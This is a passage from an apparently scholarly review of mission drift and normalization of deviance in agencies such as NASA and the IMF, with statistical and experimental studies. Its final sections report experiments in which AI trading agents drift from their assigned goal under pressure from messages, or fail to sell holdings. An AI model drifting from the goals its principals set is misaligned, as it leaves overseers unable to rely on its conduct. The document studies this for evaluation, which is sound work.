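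The case fits the model but is a weak test of it, because the authors inferred each body's preferences from a history whose outcome they already knew, and because the departure began with judges rather than the agency. It does show that the argument applies beyond bureaucrats. Anyone who can change the default policy in a system with many vetoes can make the change hard to undo.

### Where an agency's own aims come from

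The agency's preference for 8 was an assumption. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, see this as the main limit of principal-agent theory, because an analyst has to specify what the agency wants before the theory can predict anything. Sociologists had already spent decades studying what agencies want.

Robert Merton's essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) identified discipline as one reason agencies leave their mandates. An office rewards its staff for following rules reliably, because other people have to be able to predict what it will do. In time the staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even where they defeat their purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had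 interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States by going to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

This is a clear case of goal displacement, and almost the reverse of what happened with the O-rings. NASA relaxed its standard while keeping its purpose in view, whereas Balchen's officials kept their standard unchanged but lost sight of its purpose. An auditor who checks only for broken rules would find nothing wrong with Balchen's officials.

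Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines how the outside allies an agency needs can change what it does. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods, sell electricity and develop a poor region. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, and they let the state agricultural colleges run much of the farm program. The colleges had close ties to the better-off farmers and their lobby. The arrangement won the authority local support, but its agricultural staff adopted their allies' positions. They opposed other federal agencies, including one that helped tenant farmers, and fought the authority's own policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's policymaking to head off a threat from them. No single step abandoned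 the mission, but each gave the allies some say in what the authority did in return for a little more security.

An organization can also achieve its mission and then need a new one to continue. David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity behind the March of Dimes, which was set up to defeat polio. In April 1955, scientists announced that the vaccine it had paid for worked. Sills expected the foundation to look for a new goal instead of closing, partly because it had a national network of volunteers who valued the work itself. In 1958 it turned to birth defects. This was closer to replacing the mission than drifting from it, because the leaders announced the new purpose and donors could stop giving.

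Babb and Buira (2004), in *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective*, trace this line of research to Robert Michels's study of the German Social Democratic Party. Researchers in this tradition have repeatedly observed that public service organizations tend to become ends in themselves, more concerned with their own survival than with their founders' intentions.

Barnett and Finnemore extended this tradition to international organizations. They use "pathology" for behavior that comes from an organization's own bureaucratic culture and undermines its stated goals. They describe five mechanisms that produce it, including Merton's. United Nations missions, for example, came to treat elections as the mark of success in a country recovering from war, and held them even where officials thought it was too early. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic separation that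 the UN had intervened to prevent.

Experts may also assume that what worked in one country will work in another. Critics of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) say it called for budget cuts and high interest rates in the Asian financial crisis, much as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been spending recklessly. Such errors last longer when an organization is insulated from feedback. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer who thought the UN had arranged its "lessons learned" conferences on Somalia so that nothing embarrassing could emerge. Divisions within an organization can also push it toward different goals because each has its own idea of the mission.

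The remaining mechanism is normalization of deviance, which they take from Vaughan. They add that staff turnover contributes to it, because later decision-makers may not know that anyone ever thought the practice risky.

Their example is the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR. Before 1980 it regarded sending refugees home as only one of three lasting solutions, alongside settling them in the country they had fled to or in a third country. Return had to be safe and voluntary, since refugee law forbids sending people back into danger. Many commentators say the agency then gradually relaxed these requirements. In its manuals and resolutions, it began to weigh refugees' protection against other goals, such as building peace, and involuntary returns became more frequent.

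The steps, the paper trail and the change of language all resemble the history of the shuttle's foam. But Barnett and Finnemore say they know of no study of normalization in the decisions of international organizations, so this is an illustration drawn from other people's accounts. Their description also suggests a rival explanation, that officials who yield to the governments they answer to may know they are lowering the standard. The agency's legal division defended refugees' rights, while its regional bureaus were more willing to risk returning refugees if that would satisfy member states.

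### Who widened the IMF's mandate

The IMF is a good case for separating these explanations, because each loan comes with a Letter of Intent that sets out what the borrower promises to do. At Bretton Woods in 1944, its founders gave it two main tasks, which Phenomenal World (2024) describes as overseeing a system of pegged exchange rates and lending to countries that had trouble paying for imports or servicing their foreign debt. The founding Articles of Agreement did not provide for attaching conditions to loans.

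Babb and Buira trace the growth of those conditions through the letters. Peru's first agreement, in 1954, was two pages long and had no explicit performance criteria, the conditions a government must meet to keep receiving the money. The 1963 agreement was six pages long and included fiscal and monetary targets. By 1993 the agreement was thirteen pages long, and Peru also promised to open up trade, privatize and deregulate its labor law.

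The broader figures moved in the same direction. Structural conditions call for changes to a country's economic institutions, such as the sale of state companies, that are much harder to reverse than a budget target. The average program had 2 structural performance criteria in 1987, 6 in 1990, 12 in 1995 and 16 in 1997. They grew by about 23 percent a year, too fast for anyone to miss. The average then fell to 12 by 1999. Counts of all structural commitments, including looser ones, peaked in the Asian crisis, with 73 for Thailand, 94 for South Korea and 140 for Indonesia.

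Babb and Buira compare the growth to geological layers, with each new kind of condition added on top of the earlier ones. They attribute each layer to a different cause.

IMF staff did the most to attach conditions to loans in the 1950s. They developed a theory that blamed persistent payments deficits on excessive domestic credit, and a technique for turning the theory into targets. The department for Latin America and the Caribbean applied the technique first, and other departments copied it. Babb and Buira regard this as ordinary bureaucratic consolidation, in which procedures become standard. The IMF's founders had disagreed about conditions. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, had wanted loans without them, whereas Phenomenal World reports that Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury pushed for conditions and eventually got them. The original mandate was a compromise, and practice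 moved toward what the United States, the strongest member, had wanted.

In the 1970s, the collapse of pegged exchange rates ended one of the Fund's two original jobs, and cheap private credit drew away many of its borrowers. Its position resembled that of the polio foundation after the vaccine. At first the staff softened their conditions to attract borrowers. The debt crisis of 1982 then gave the Fund a central role in working with private banks to prevent defaults. Among letters from six Latin American and Caribbean countries, fewer than 20 percent made staying current on foreign payments a performance criterion between 1972 and 1981, compared with nearly 80 percent between 1982 and 1996.

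Babb and Buira mainly blame the US Treasury for the structural conditions of the 1980s and 1990s. They call this "mission push" because the demand came from the Fund's most powerful member. Some of the older staff objected. Joseph Gold, who had long directed the legal department, denied that the Fund's purposes gave it jurisdiction over economic growth. Jacques Polak, who had written the staff's original monetary theory, opposed amending the Articles to make the free movement of capital part of the Fund's mission. The founding Articles had protected governments' right to control capital flows.

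These objections count against the idea that the staff as a body were reaching for more power, but two distinguished dissenters cannot speak for the whole staff. Babb and Buira also had a point of view, since Buira worked for the secretariat of the G24, which represents developing countries in debates about the Fund, and they presented the paper at a G24 meeting. The structural conditions also came with more discretion for the Fund's management and staff over whether a loan would continue, so the staff had something to gain from the change even if they didn't start it.

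More recent evidence again suggests that staff contribute to mission drift. *Global Governance Unbound* (2024) analyzes the topics of 3,571 papers that IMF staff published between 2004 and 2018. The range widened moderately to include topics such as climate change and gender equality, while research on the core subjects of macroeconomic stability and short-term payments problems became less prominent. The paper attributes this shift to incentives. New topics help staff show that they are relevant and gain autonomy, especially where the subject is technical, and help the IMF's leaders make their mark.

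Staff have the most freedom in research papers, so a study of those papers is likely to find staff initiative. *Global Governance Unbound* therefore also examines lending. It finds that in recent years, countries that improved on gender equality or suffered worse climate disasters received larger and more frequent loans. The link with disasters is hard to interpret because a hurricane that wipes out a country's exports creates the kind of payments problem that the Fund has always lent for.

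The staff, the members and outside events all contributed, in proportions that changed over time. A critic who looks only at the length of Peru's letters will see one steady process and will probably attribute it to whichever party they already distrust.

### When the principal asks for more

If the US Treasury wanted structural conditions, the Fund did what its most powerful principal wanted. This is still mission creep, because the Fund's list of tasks grew, but it is doubtful that it is also bureaucratic drift. The same doubt applies to many famous cases of agencies said to have escaped control. According to *Global Governance Unbound*, the United States also pressed the World Bank in the early 2000s to do more about the environment.

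The worked example shows why outsiders find the two hard to tell apart. If policy moves from 4.5 to 6, an agency that prefers 8 may have moved it as far as it could. Or the President, who prefers 6, may have asked the head of the agency for the change. In both cases the policy is the same, the President is satisfied and both chambers are dissatisfied. Outsiders can distinguish the two only with evidence of who asked for what, and when.

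An agency can appear to drift when its principal's preferences have changed but its own behavior has not. In 1979 members of Congress attacked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, for its aggressive investigations, and many observers took it for a runaway agency. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that the commission had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted, until new members with different views took over the relevant Senate subcommittee. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle later used the term "coalitional drift" for the risk that new politicians will pull a policy away from the bargain their predecessors made. Guarding against drift by the agency can make coalitional drift more likely, because an agency that today's politicians can easily steer will be just as easy for their successors to steer.

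A principal's request does not always show that an agency has kept to its mandate, though, because agencies help create the demands they later satisfy. McNollgast (the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) describes this for the space shuttle in *The Political Economy of Law*. As spending on the shuttle rose, more contractors and supporters of human spaceflight came to depend on it. They cared a great deal about the date of the first launch, and Congress pressed NASA to fly soon despite misgivings among the people running the program. On this account, some of the production pressure that Vaughan found inside NASA came from its principals, who were responding to a constituency that the program had created.

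Principals also disagree with one another. The US Treasury is one member of the IMF among many, and borrowing countries are members too. Conditions that Washington requested could still depart from what the membership had agreed in 1944. Whether an agency has drifted therefore depends on whether one compares its conduct with the founding text, with the current wishes of all its principals, or with those of the strongest. Critics of the IMF usually have the founding text in mind. Scholars who think that politicians control their agencies tend to compare them with the current wishes of those in power, and the two camps can agree on every fact and still reach opposite verdicts. (Microfinance lenders face a similar charge when they move from poor clients to richer ones, and there researchers have data on many organizations.)

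### Controls, and how well they work

The simplest control is a law that states exactly what the agency must achieve, leaving it little room to choose. McCubbins and colleagues recommend this where the coalition can state its agreement in terms of outcomes. This approach fails where the right policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing, which is often why the legislature delegated.

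Principals can also monitor their agents, and Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways of doing so, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On a police patrol, legislators or their auditors inspect a sample of what the agency does, whether or not anyone has complained. With a fire alarm, the people whom the program is meant to benefit do the watching and complain when something goes wrong. Fire alarms require much less of legislators, but they work only if the people affected know what the agency is doing and have a way to be heard, and refugees facing an involuntary return may not. Somebody must also be able to respond to the alarm, and in the worked example the House hears it but can do nothing.

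Regular reporting is cheaper than a patrol, but the agency writes the reports and can filter what they contain. NASA headquarters received a one-page version of Thiokol's eighteen pages on O-ring erosion. Barnett and Finnemore's account of the UN's conferences on Somalia suggests that an organization can also filter the lessons it draws from its experience.

Because correction after the fact is so unreliable, McCubbins and colleagues put more weight on procedures that apply before an agency changes policy, partly because they slow the agency down. Under the strictest American process, an agency must announce that it is considering a rule, invite comments, hold a hearing with cross-examination, and publish its evidence and its reasons for rejecting other findings. The delay, which people often complain about, helps the coalition because its members can act while policy 4.5 is still in force.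 They may even agree to block every departure from it before any of them knows who would gain from the next one.

Procedure also determines whose information counts. An agency with money for its own research depends less on what well-organized interests tell it. Procedure assigns the burden of proof too. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, whereas regulators had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before they could keep it off the market. Legislators can deliberately choose such rules to favor the groups they want to protect, which political scientists call stacking the deck. On the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof at NASA shifted without any such deliberate choice.

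An agency designed in this way is meant to run on "autopilot", following its intended beneficiaries as their wishes change, without new legislation. Steven Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) tested part of this idea by studying how the agency that ran Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, handled comments on a new system for paying doctors. If the procedure had stacked the deck as intended, the agency should have responded most to the doctors whom the reform was supposed to benefit. It responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall, and who therefore had a strong reason to comment. The procedure did not work as an instrument of political control, but Balla did not conclude that Congress lacked influence over the agency, since it has other means.

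The IMF's experience with loan conditions shows how a written limit can fail. In 1979 the Fund published guidelines that recommended keeping conditions to a minimum, but they placed little obligation on staff, and no loan depended on meeting them. Ten years later the number of conditions had grown dramatically, even though the guidelines had remained on paper throughout. That growth and the high failure rate of its programs led the Fund to issue new guidelines in 2002.

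Controls that principals rarely use are harder to judge. The Senate almost never rejects a president's nominee to run an agency. McNollgast reports that some scholars conclude from this that the president decides alone, while others think presidents avoid choosing anyone the Senate would refuse. The same problem affects audits, budget threats and fire alarms. A principal who never punishes an agency may have an obedient agency or may have stopped looking, and counting punishments won't show which. This helps explain why scholars have disagreed for so long about whether agencies are firmly under control or largely independent.

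A sunset clause instead gives the program an expiry date. McNollgast explains its effect through the default, which is what happens if no new law passes. Normally the default is the policy now in force, which is why the agency's move to 6 was safe. Under a sunset clause the default is no program, which can be placed at 0 in the worked example. The President can then no longer protect the 6 by vetoing changes, because a veto would end the program, so all three bodies have to bargain again.

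They won't necessarily return to 4.5. McNollgast points out that being able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer matters much more when the alternative is nothing. If the House writes the renewal bill and the others can only accept or refuse it, the House can get 3, because the Senate and the President both prefer 3 to 0. If the Senate writes it, the policy will be 5.

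## Statistical studies and experiments with people

The histories of NASA and the IMF don't show how often organizations depart from their standards or which pressures matter most. Studies that count events across many organizations can help estimate how often this happens. Experiments can help identify the causes, because the researcher decides what people see before they choose.

### Thirty-three studies from many industries

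Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk. They found 147 and kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle disasters, so the collection gives some idea of whether Vaughan's concept is useful outside NASA.

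Writers in many industries have found the concept of normalization of deviance useful. Fourteen of the papers concern healthcare, and others cover fields such as firefighting and food processing. In some operating rooms, staff disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient is fully awake so that the next operation can start on time. On some rail journeys, drivers pass caution signals the whole way and no longer treat them as warnings.

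Sedlar and colleagues sorted what the papers described into seven factors. Four are organizational: production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, and culture. The others are growing used to risk, the absence of bad consequences, and the quality of the response to early warnings. Production pressure appears in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Growing used to risk appears in only 3 of them, but in 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries. The reviewers suggest that healthcare's habit of blaming individuals may keep the subject hidden. However, these figures count what authors chose to discuss, so they may reflect those choices more than conditions in hospitals.

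Two of the review's observations complicate the picture from NASA. A new safeguard can make workers less careful, because they may treat it as the solution and skip the older checks. People also break rules for good reasons. Firefighters complain that protective equipment slows a rescue, and clinicians leave out steps to spare patients discomfort. Deaths in such work can come from following bad rules as well as from breaking good ones.

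The evidence behind the seven factors is thin. Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual articles, and most of the rest rely on case studies, accident reports, malpractice claims or interviews. None of the designs listed in the review tracks how far a group's practice moved from its standard over time. One person did all the coding, and the team did not grade the papers for quality. The absence of bad consequences was bound to appear often because it is part of Vaughan's definition. A researcher discussing the review in an interview in Safety+Health's *The role of 'normalization of deviance' in workplace injuries* called the topic under-researched. The review shows that safety specialists in many fields recognize the pattern, but it cannot show how often shortcuts spread, because nobody collected data on comparable workplaces where they did not.

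Sedlar and colleagues describe one study that does follow an organization over time. Robin Dillon and three colleagues plotted the anomalies that NASA reported on each shuttle mission before and after the two disasters. Early missions produced far more reports than the later missions that preceded the accidents. Dillon's team thought that NASA had probably grown used to the anomalies rather than fixed them. Successful repairs would also reduce the number of reports, but NASA reclassified at least some problems without solving them, as the history of the foam shows.

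Other researchers compare groups of workers instead of years. *Occupational health and safety culture in coal mining* found that underground miners in Türkiye reported lower safety awareness than surface and workshop staff, and took this as support for the idea that long exposure dulls the sense of danger. The comparison does not show that anyone's awareness fell, because the two groups may have differed in training or supervision from the start.

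### Do organizations learn from failure but not from success?

If a clean record makes people complacent and a disaster makes them careful, organizations should improve more after failures than after successes. *Failing to Learn* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) tested this on orbital rocket launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study used more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. After a year, they also kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

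If those rates held every year, after five years an organization would retain about 56 percent of what it learned from a failure (0.89⁵) and less than 1 percent of what it learned from a success. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, a 2010 University of Colorado Denver release, adds that the two researchers found little significant learning from success but did not rule it out in other settings.

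The result would be good statistical evidence that success reduces caution, but the usual method has a serious flaw. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) examined regressions that predict the next outcome from running totals of earlier successes and failures. They found that these regressions show learning from failure even in random data. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use this approach.

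A short example shows why. Suppose an organization makes ten attempts, and the fifth and tenth happen to fail.

| Attempt | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Success |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | Failure |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Success |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | Success |
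| 10 | 8 | 1 | Failure |

One attempt in five fails in each half of the table, so the organization has not improved. But among attempts with the same number of earlier failures, the one that fails always comes last, when the count of earlier successes is highest. In an ordinary linear regression on these ten rows, each earlier success therefore raises the estimated risk of failure by 20 percentage points. Because the failure rate is the same in both halves, each earlier failure has to lower the estimated risk by 80 points to offset this. The organization thus appears to learn from its failures and to become more likely to fail as its successes accumulate.

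The second problem Bennett and Snyder identify is that the running totals behave like a random walk, so the usual thresholds for statistical significance do not apply. They generated 1,000 artificial series of 1,000 attempts each, with a constant 1 percent risk of failure. The standard method produced significant results far more often than the 5 percent expected by chance.

They then tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a death within a day of the operation as a failure. When they assigned the deaths at random, each earlier death at a transplant center seemed to lower the next patient's risk by 0.35 percentage points. The real deaths showed an apparent benefit only about half as large, which a researcher who had seen only the real data would have reported as learning from failure.

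Bennett and Snyder recommend counting only the failures in a fixed number of recent attempts. With this method, a death at the previous operation was associated with a risk about 0.7 percentage points higher for the next patient, on a base of roughly 1.2 percent, although the estimate was imprecise. Deaths further back among the last ten operations had no clear association with the outcome. Operations at a center were about nine days apart on average, so this tests for learning over roughly three months. A launch organization may ground its rockets for longer than that while it investigates, and the test could miss slower learning.

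Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyze the launch data, and they say that a study's controls may reduce the problem, so Madsen and Desai's finding is in doubt but not refuted. However, Madsen and Desai found the pattern that the flaw tends to produce, so their study is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a sounder method.

### Near misses in the air

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Airlines have few accidents and many near misses, so they are useful for studying how people respond to a warning that did no harm.

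Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analyzed US airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. Airlines improved their safety after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses with obvious danger. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The Enterprise's *BYU study* lists some of the events considered harmless, such as a crew member becoming incapacitated, faulty cockpit displays, and poor handling of an aircraft slowing after touchdown.

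Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that an airline learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before. This would explain how a risky habit can survive in an industry that monitors itself closely. On March 5, 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal blast fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before. Madsen and colleagues regard this as a clear case of normalization of deviance.

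Near misses can be hard to interpret even for people who take them seriously. In one month of surveillance at four airports, no two aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened 21 times at Atlanta and 5 times at Memphis, but Memphis had the higher rate, at about 30 for every 100,000 times aircraft came near each other, compared with 8 at Atlanta. Either figure might reflect danger or controllers' skill at working with small gaps, so an organization that wants to believe in its own skill can find support for that in the same record.

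The airline study also uses regressions of later safety on past events, so Bennett and Snyder's warning may apply to it too. But a general tendency for such regressions to show learning in random data would not obviously explain why airlines appeared to learn from frightening near misses and not from dull ones.

### Caution that fades and returns

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler's *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) proposes that drift can reverse, with companies moving back and forth between a focus on safety and a focus on other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. One of the researchers explains in Avnet's *Never Again…* that they studied 146 pharmaceutical companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and tested their drugs more.

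The caution later declined. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) gives several reasons, including staff turnover, new executives, reorganization, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a long period without serious errors. Journalists, lobby groups and government agencies push organizations toward caution, especially after a disaster.

Visible harm can therefore interrupt normalization of deviance and restore the old standard, at least for a time, so the length of time without such harm matters as much as the size of each departure from the standard. A researcher who observes a company for only two or three years may see only the decline in standards or only the recovery, and draw the wrong conclusion about the company's long-run direction.

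### Loan size as a measure of mission drift

Microfinance institutions lend small sums to people ordinary banks turn away. Critics accuse them of mission drift when they move toward better-off customers, whose larger loans cost less to manage per dollar lent. These lenders are numerous and publish their accounts, so researchers can look for drift across the whole industry instead of studying one notorious case.

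Researchers usually measure mission drift in microfinance by average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), by Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, applied this measure to lenders in many countries over eleven years and also checked for shifts from group to individual loans, toward cities, or away from women. Average loans had not grown in the industry as a whole, and there was no general move toward individual loans or urban customers. Lenders with higher profits or higher costs per customer did tend to make larger loans. The pressure that critics describe may therefore be real, even though it had not caused a general shift across the industry.

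However, average loan size is a poor guide to who the customers are. Many lenders offer a small first loan and increase it when the borrower repays. If a hundred people borrow $100 each in one year and $150 each in the next, the average rises by half although the customers are the same. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz made this point in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011), and added that a lender may deliberately take on some richer customers to pay for loans to poorer ones.

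Average loan size can also miss drift that has happened. Suppose a lender has a hundred poor customers who borrow $200 each. Later it has eighty poor customers who borrow $150 and twenty richer ones who borrow $400. The average is still $200, but one customer in five no longer fits the mission. Mersland and Strøm's other measures can catch some of this drift, but a measure of rural lending would miss it if the richer customers also lived in villages. Their result is evidence against the view that every organization under financial pressure abandons its purpose. It can't show that individual lenders kept to their missions, because lenders moving in opposite directions would cancel out in an industry average.

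### How a near miss makes people bolder

Unlike these statistical studies, experiments can show how people make a decision, and the research on near misses began with experiments. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) starts from the idea that people judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards.

Their first study asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager. Everyone read about the same kind of decisions, but the mission ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck separated from the failure. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

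In further experiments, people made a risky choice themselves. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed participants data about possible failures, followed by a final paragraph on earlier near misses that the comparison group did not see. Those who read about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt less at risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley think this feeling led to their choice.

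A good record should sometimes make people bolder, so it helps to work out when becoming bolder is a mistake. Suppose that, before there is any record, a practice is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe.

| | Disaster | Near miss | Uneventful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous practice | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Fairly safe practice | 1% | 3% | 96% |

Before anyone tries a practice that may be dangerous, the estimated risk of disaster is 5.5 percent. After a near miss, someone who records only that there was no disaster should lower the estimate to 5.3 percent. Someone who records the near miss should raise it to 9.2 percent, because near misses are ten times as common if the practice is dangerous. Both people apply the rules of probability correctly, but the first leaves out the near miss. NASA made a similar mistake in an October 2002 slide that recorded 112 flights only as having no serious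 foam damage.

The way a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when a near miss looked like a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when it looked like a disaster that almost happened. This fits the airline data, in which companies learned only from plainly dangerous events.

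The studies agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. At least one of Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley worked on the launch study, the airline study, the count of shuttle anomalies and both papers of near-miss experiments, so replication by other researchers would add more than replication by these three. The experiments also end after one or two decisions about an imaginary hazard. They show one step of normalization, in which people mistake luck for safety, but not whether such steps add up over months in people who will suffer if they are wrong.

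### Gradual and abrupt misconduct

The reviewer in the arithmetic of the moving baseline accepted any request within 2 percent of the last one. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested whether real reviewers behave this way. In four laboratory studies, participants whose job was to catch other people's cheating were less likely to object when it grew little by little than when it arrived in a single jump. Gino and Bazerman called this the slippery-slope effect and attributed at least part of it to a failure to notice slow change.

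*When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* would be the most direct human evidence for the moving baseline, but its reliability is uncertain. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other work and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the misconduct. Journals have retracted four papers that she co-wrote, but not this one. Misconduct elsewhere does not prove that this paper's data are false, but it is reasonable to put little weight on the paper unless independent researchers obtain the same result.

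In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues gave participants several rounds of tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. The temptation grew gradually for some participants and became large suddenly for others. Those who faced the gradual increase cheated more. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, meaning the excuses that let people do wrong without feeling that they have. Encouraging participants to focus on avoiding mistakes weakened the effect.

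Welsh's results are evidence, independent of Gino's data, that small steps matter. Welsh's participants knew what they were doing and found reasons for it, whereas Gino and Bazerman's reviewers apparently failed to notice what somebody else was doing. An organization could have both problems at once, with a worker who excuses each step and a supervisor who overlooks it. Showing the supervisor the original standard beside the current practice should help them notice the difference, but it may do little for a worker who already knows the standard and has an excuse for departing from it.

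### When clear cases become rare

People's standards can also become stricter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first about half the dots were blue. When the researchers made blue dots rare, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

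The same thing happened with more serious judgments. As threatening faces became rare, participants started to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject harmless ones. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it.

This result is compatible with normalization of deviance, even though people became stricter as bad cases disappeared, because different things were rare in the two settings. In the shuttle program, disasters were rare while damaged rings and lost foam were common. In Levari's experiments, the thing being judged became rare, and participants could not see whether their earlier judgments had done harm. His team also ran the color experiment in reverse, and participants became less likely to call a given dot blue as blue dots became more common. Similarly, a safety officer who sees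 foam damage after nearly every flight might stop counting the milder cases as damage without thinking about risk at all.

A group's standard can move because the mix of cases has changed, even if nobody is under pressure and nobody has been lucky. This is a simpler explanation than Vaughan's for some of the change in how people described the foam. It does not explain signed waivers, because someone had to recognize a departure from the standard to sign one.

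### Which effects need other people

In the experiments, people make decisions alone, with no boss or colleagues to please and no budget to meet. They still treat a lucky escape as a success, excuse a larger wrong after a series of smaller ones, and change where they draw the boundary of a category when the mix of cases changes. The reviewers in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* also judged alone, though they were judging someone else's conduct. Sedlar and colleagues describe how workers learn to ignore alarms that are often false. This probably doesn't require a group either, since an operator working alone could learn to do the same.

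Much of what Sedlar and colleagues found can happen only in a group. Experienced staff teach shortcuts to newcomers, who have neither the knowledge nor the standing to object. Supervisors leave rule-breaking unpunished because it raises output, and people stop reporting problems when they expect blame or expect that nothing will change. One hospital's incident reporting system was so slow and awkward that staff left recurring problems out of it. The forgetting described in the drug company study also depends partly on staff turnover.

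Group and individual effects can reinforce one another. A pilot who has survived ten steep landings may feel safe without encouragement from others. If that pilot trains others, they adopt the confidence without having made the landings or remembering how close some came to an accident. Researchers have not measured how much each effect contributes in a working organization, and the interviews and accident reports that most of the field relies on are poorly suited to separating the two.

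An effect that appears when one person judges alone is more plausible in a single AI agent than an effect that depends on protecting careers or training newcomers. This makes it worth testing for in agents, but it isn't evidence that they show it. The human experiments suggest a design for such a test. A researcher can give two copies of the same agent identical instructions and records of earlier steps that differ only in whether a near miss is presented as a success or as a warning.

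## Experiments on AI agents during one long run

In the main experiments on goal drift, researchers give agents the same instructions but different records of past work, then compare what the agents do. The best-known experiments use a simulated stock market that Arike and colleagues built in 2025.

### The stock-trading test

The agent manages a fund with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions. Arike and colleagues sorted the stocks into a profitable group and a low-emission group, so every purchase serves one goal at the expense of the other. The agent then receives messages that push it toward the competing goal. News articles report that rival funds are doing better, stakeholders and employees complain by email, and coworkers interrupt with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, articles praise the fund's new strategy.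 No message tells the agent to change its goal. The messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, such as by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80 percent of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60 percent under pressure, it scores 0.2. A second score measures inaction, which means keeping stocks that the agent should have sold.

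Arike and colleagues tested four models that are now outdated: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run. When the instructions simply told the models to maximize profit, their final drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding two sentences that called profit the "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore emissions removed nearly all of the drift.

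A harder version tests for something close to goal displacement. The agent first pursues profit to make the fund large enough to influence companies. It must then notice when the fund reaches its target size and go back to minimizing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and at worst left a few old holdings unsold. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell old holdings than by buying the wrong stocks.

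### Distance or precedent?

An agent that keeps pursuing the temporary goal may have lost track of an instruction far back in a long text, or it may be copying the behavior in its own record. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these causes by replacing the record of the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Agents drifted much less with this filler in almost every case, so the length of the text explains little of the drift.

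Arike and colleagues then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and tool calls with a nonsense sentence. An agent that only copied would answer with more nonsense, buy nothing and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. Models that were more susceptible to the nonsense also tended to have drifted more in the original test, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call this result only suggestive. The test is also limited because copying nonsense is different from adopting a goal.

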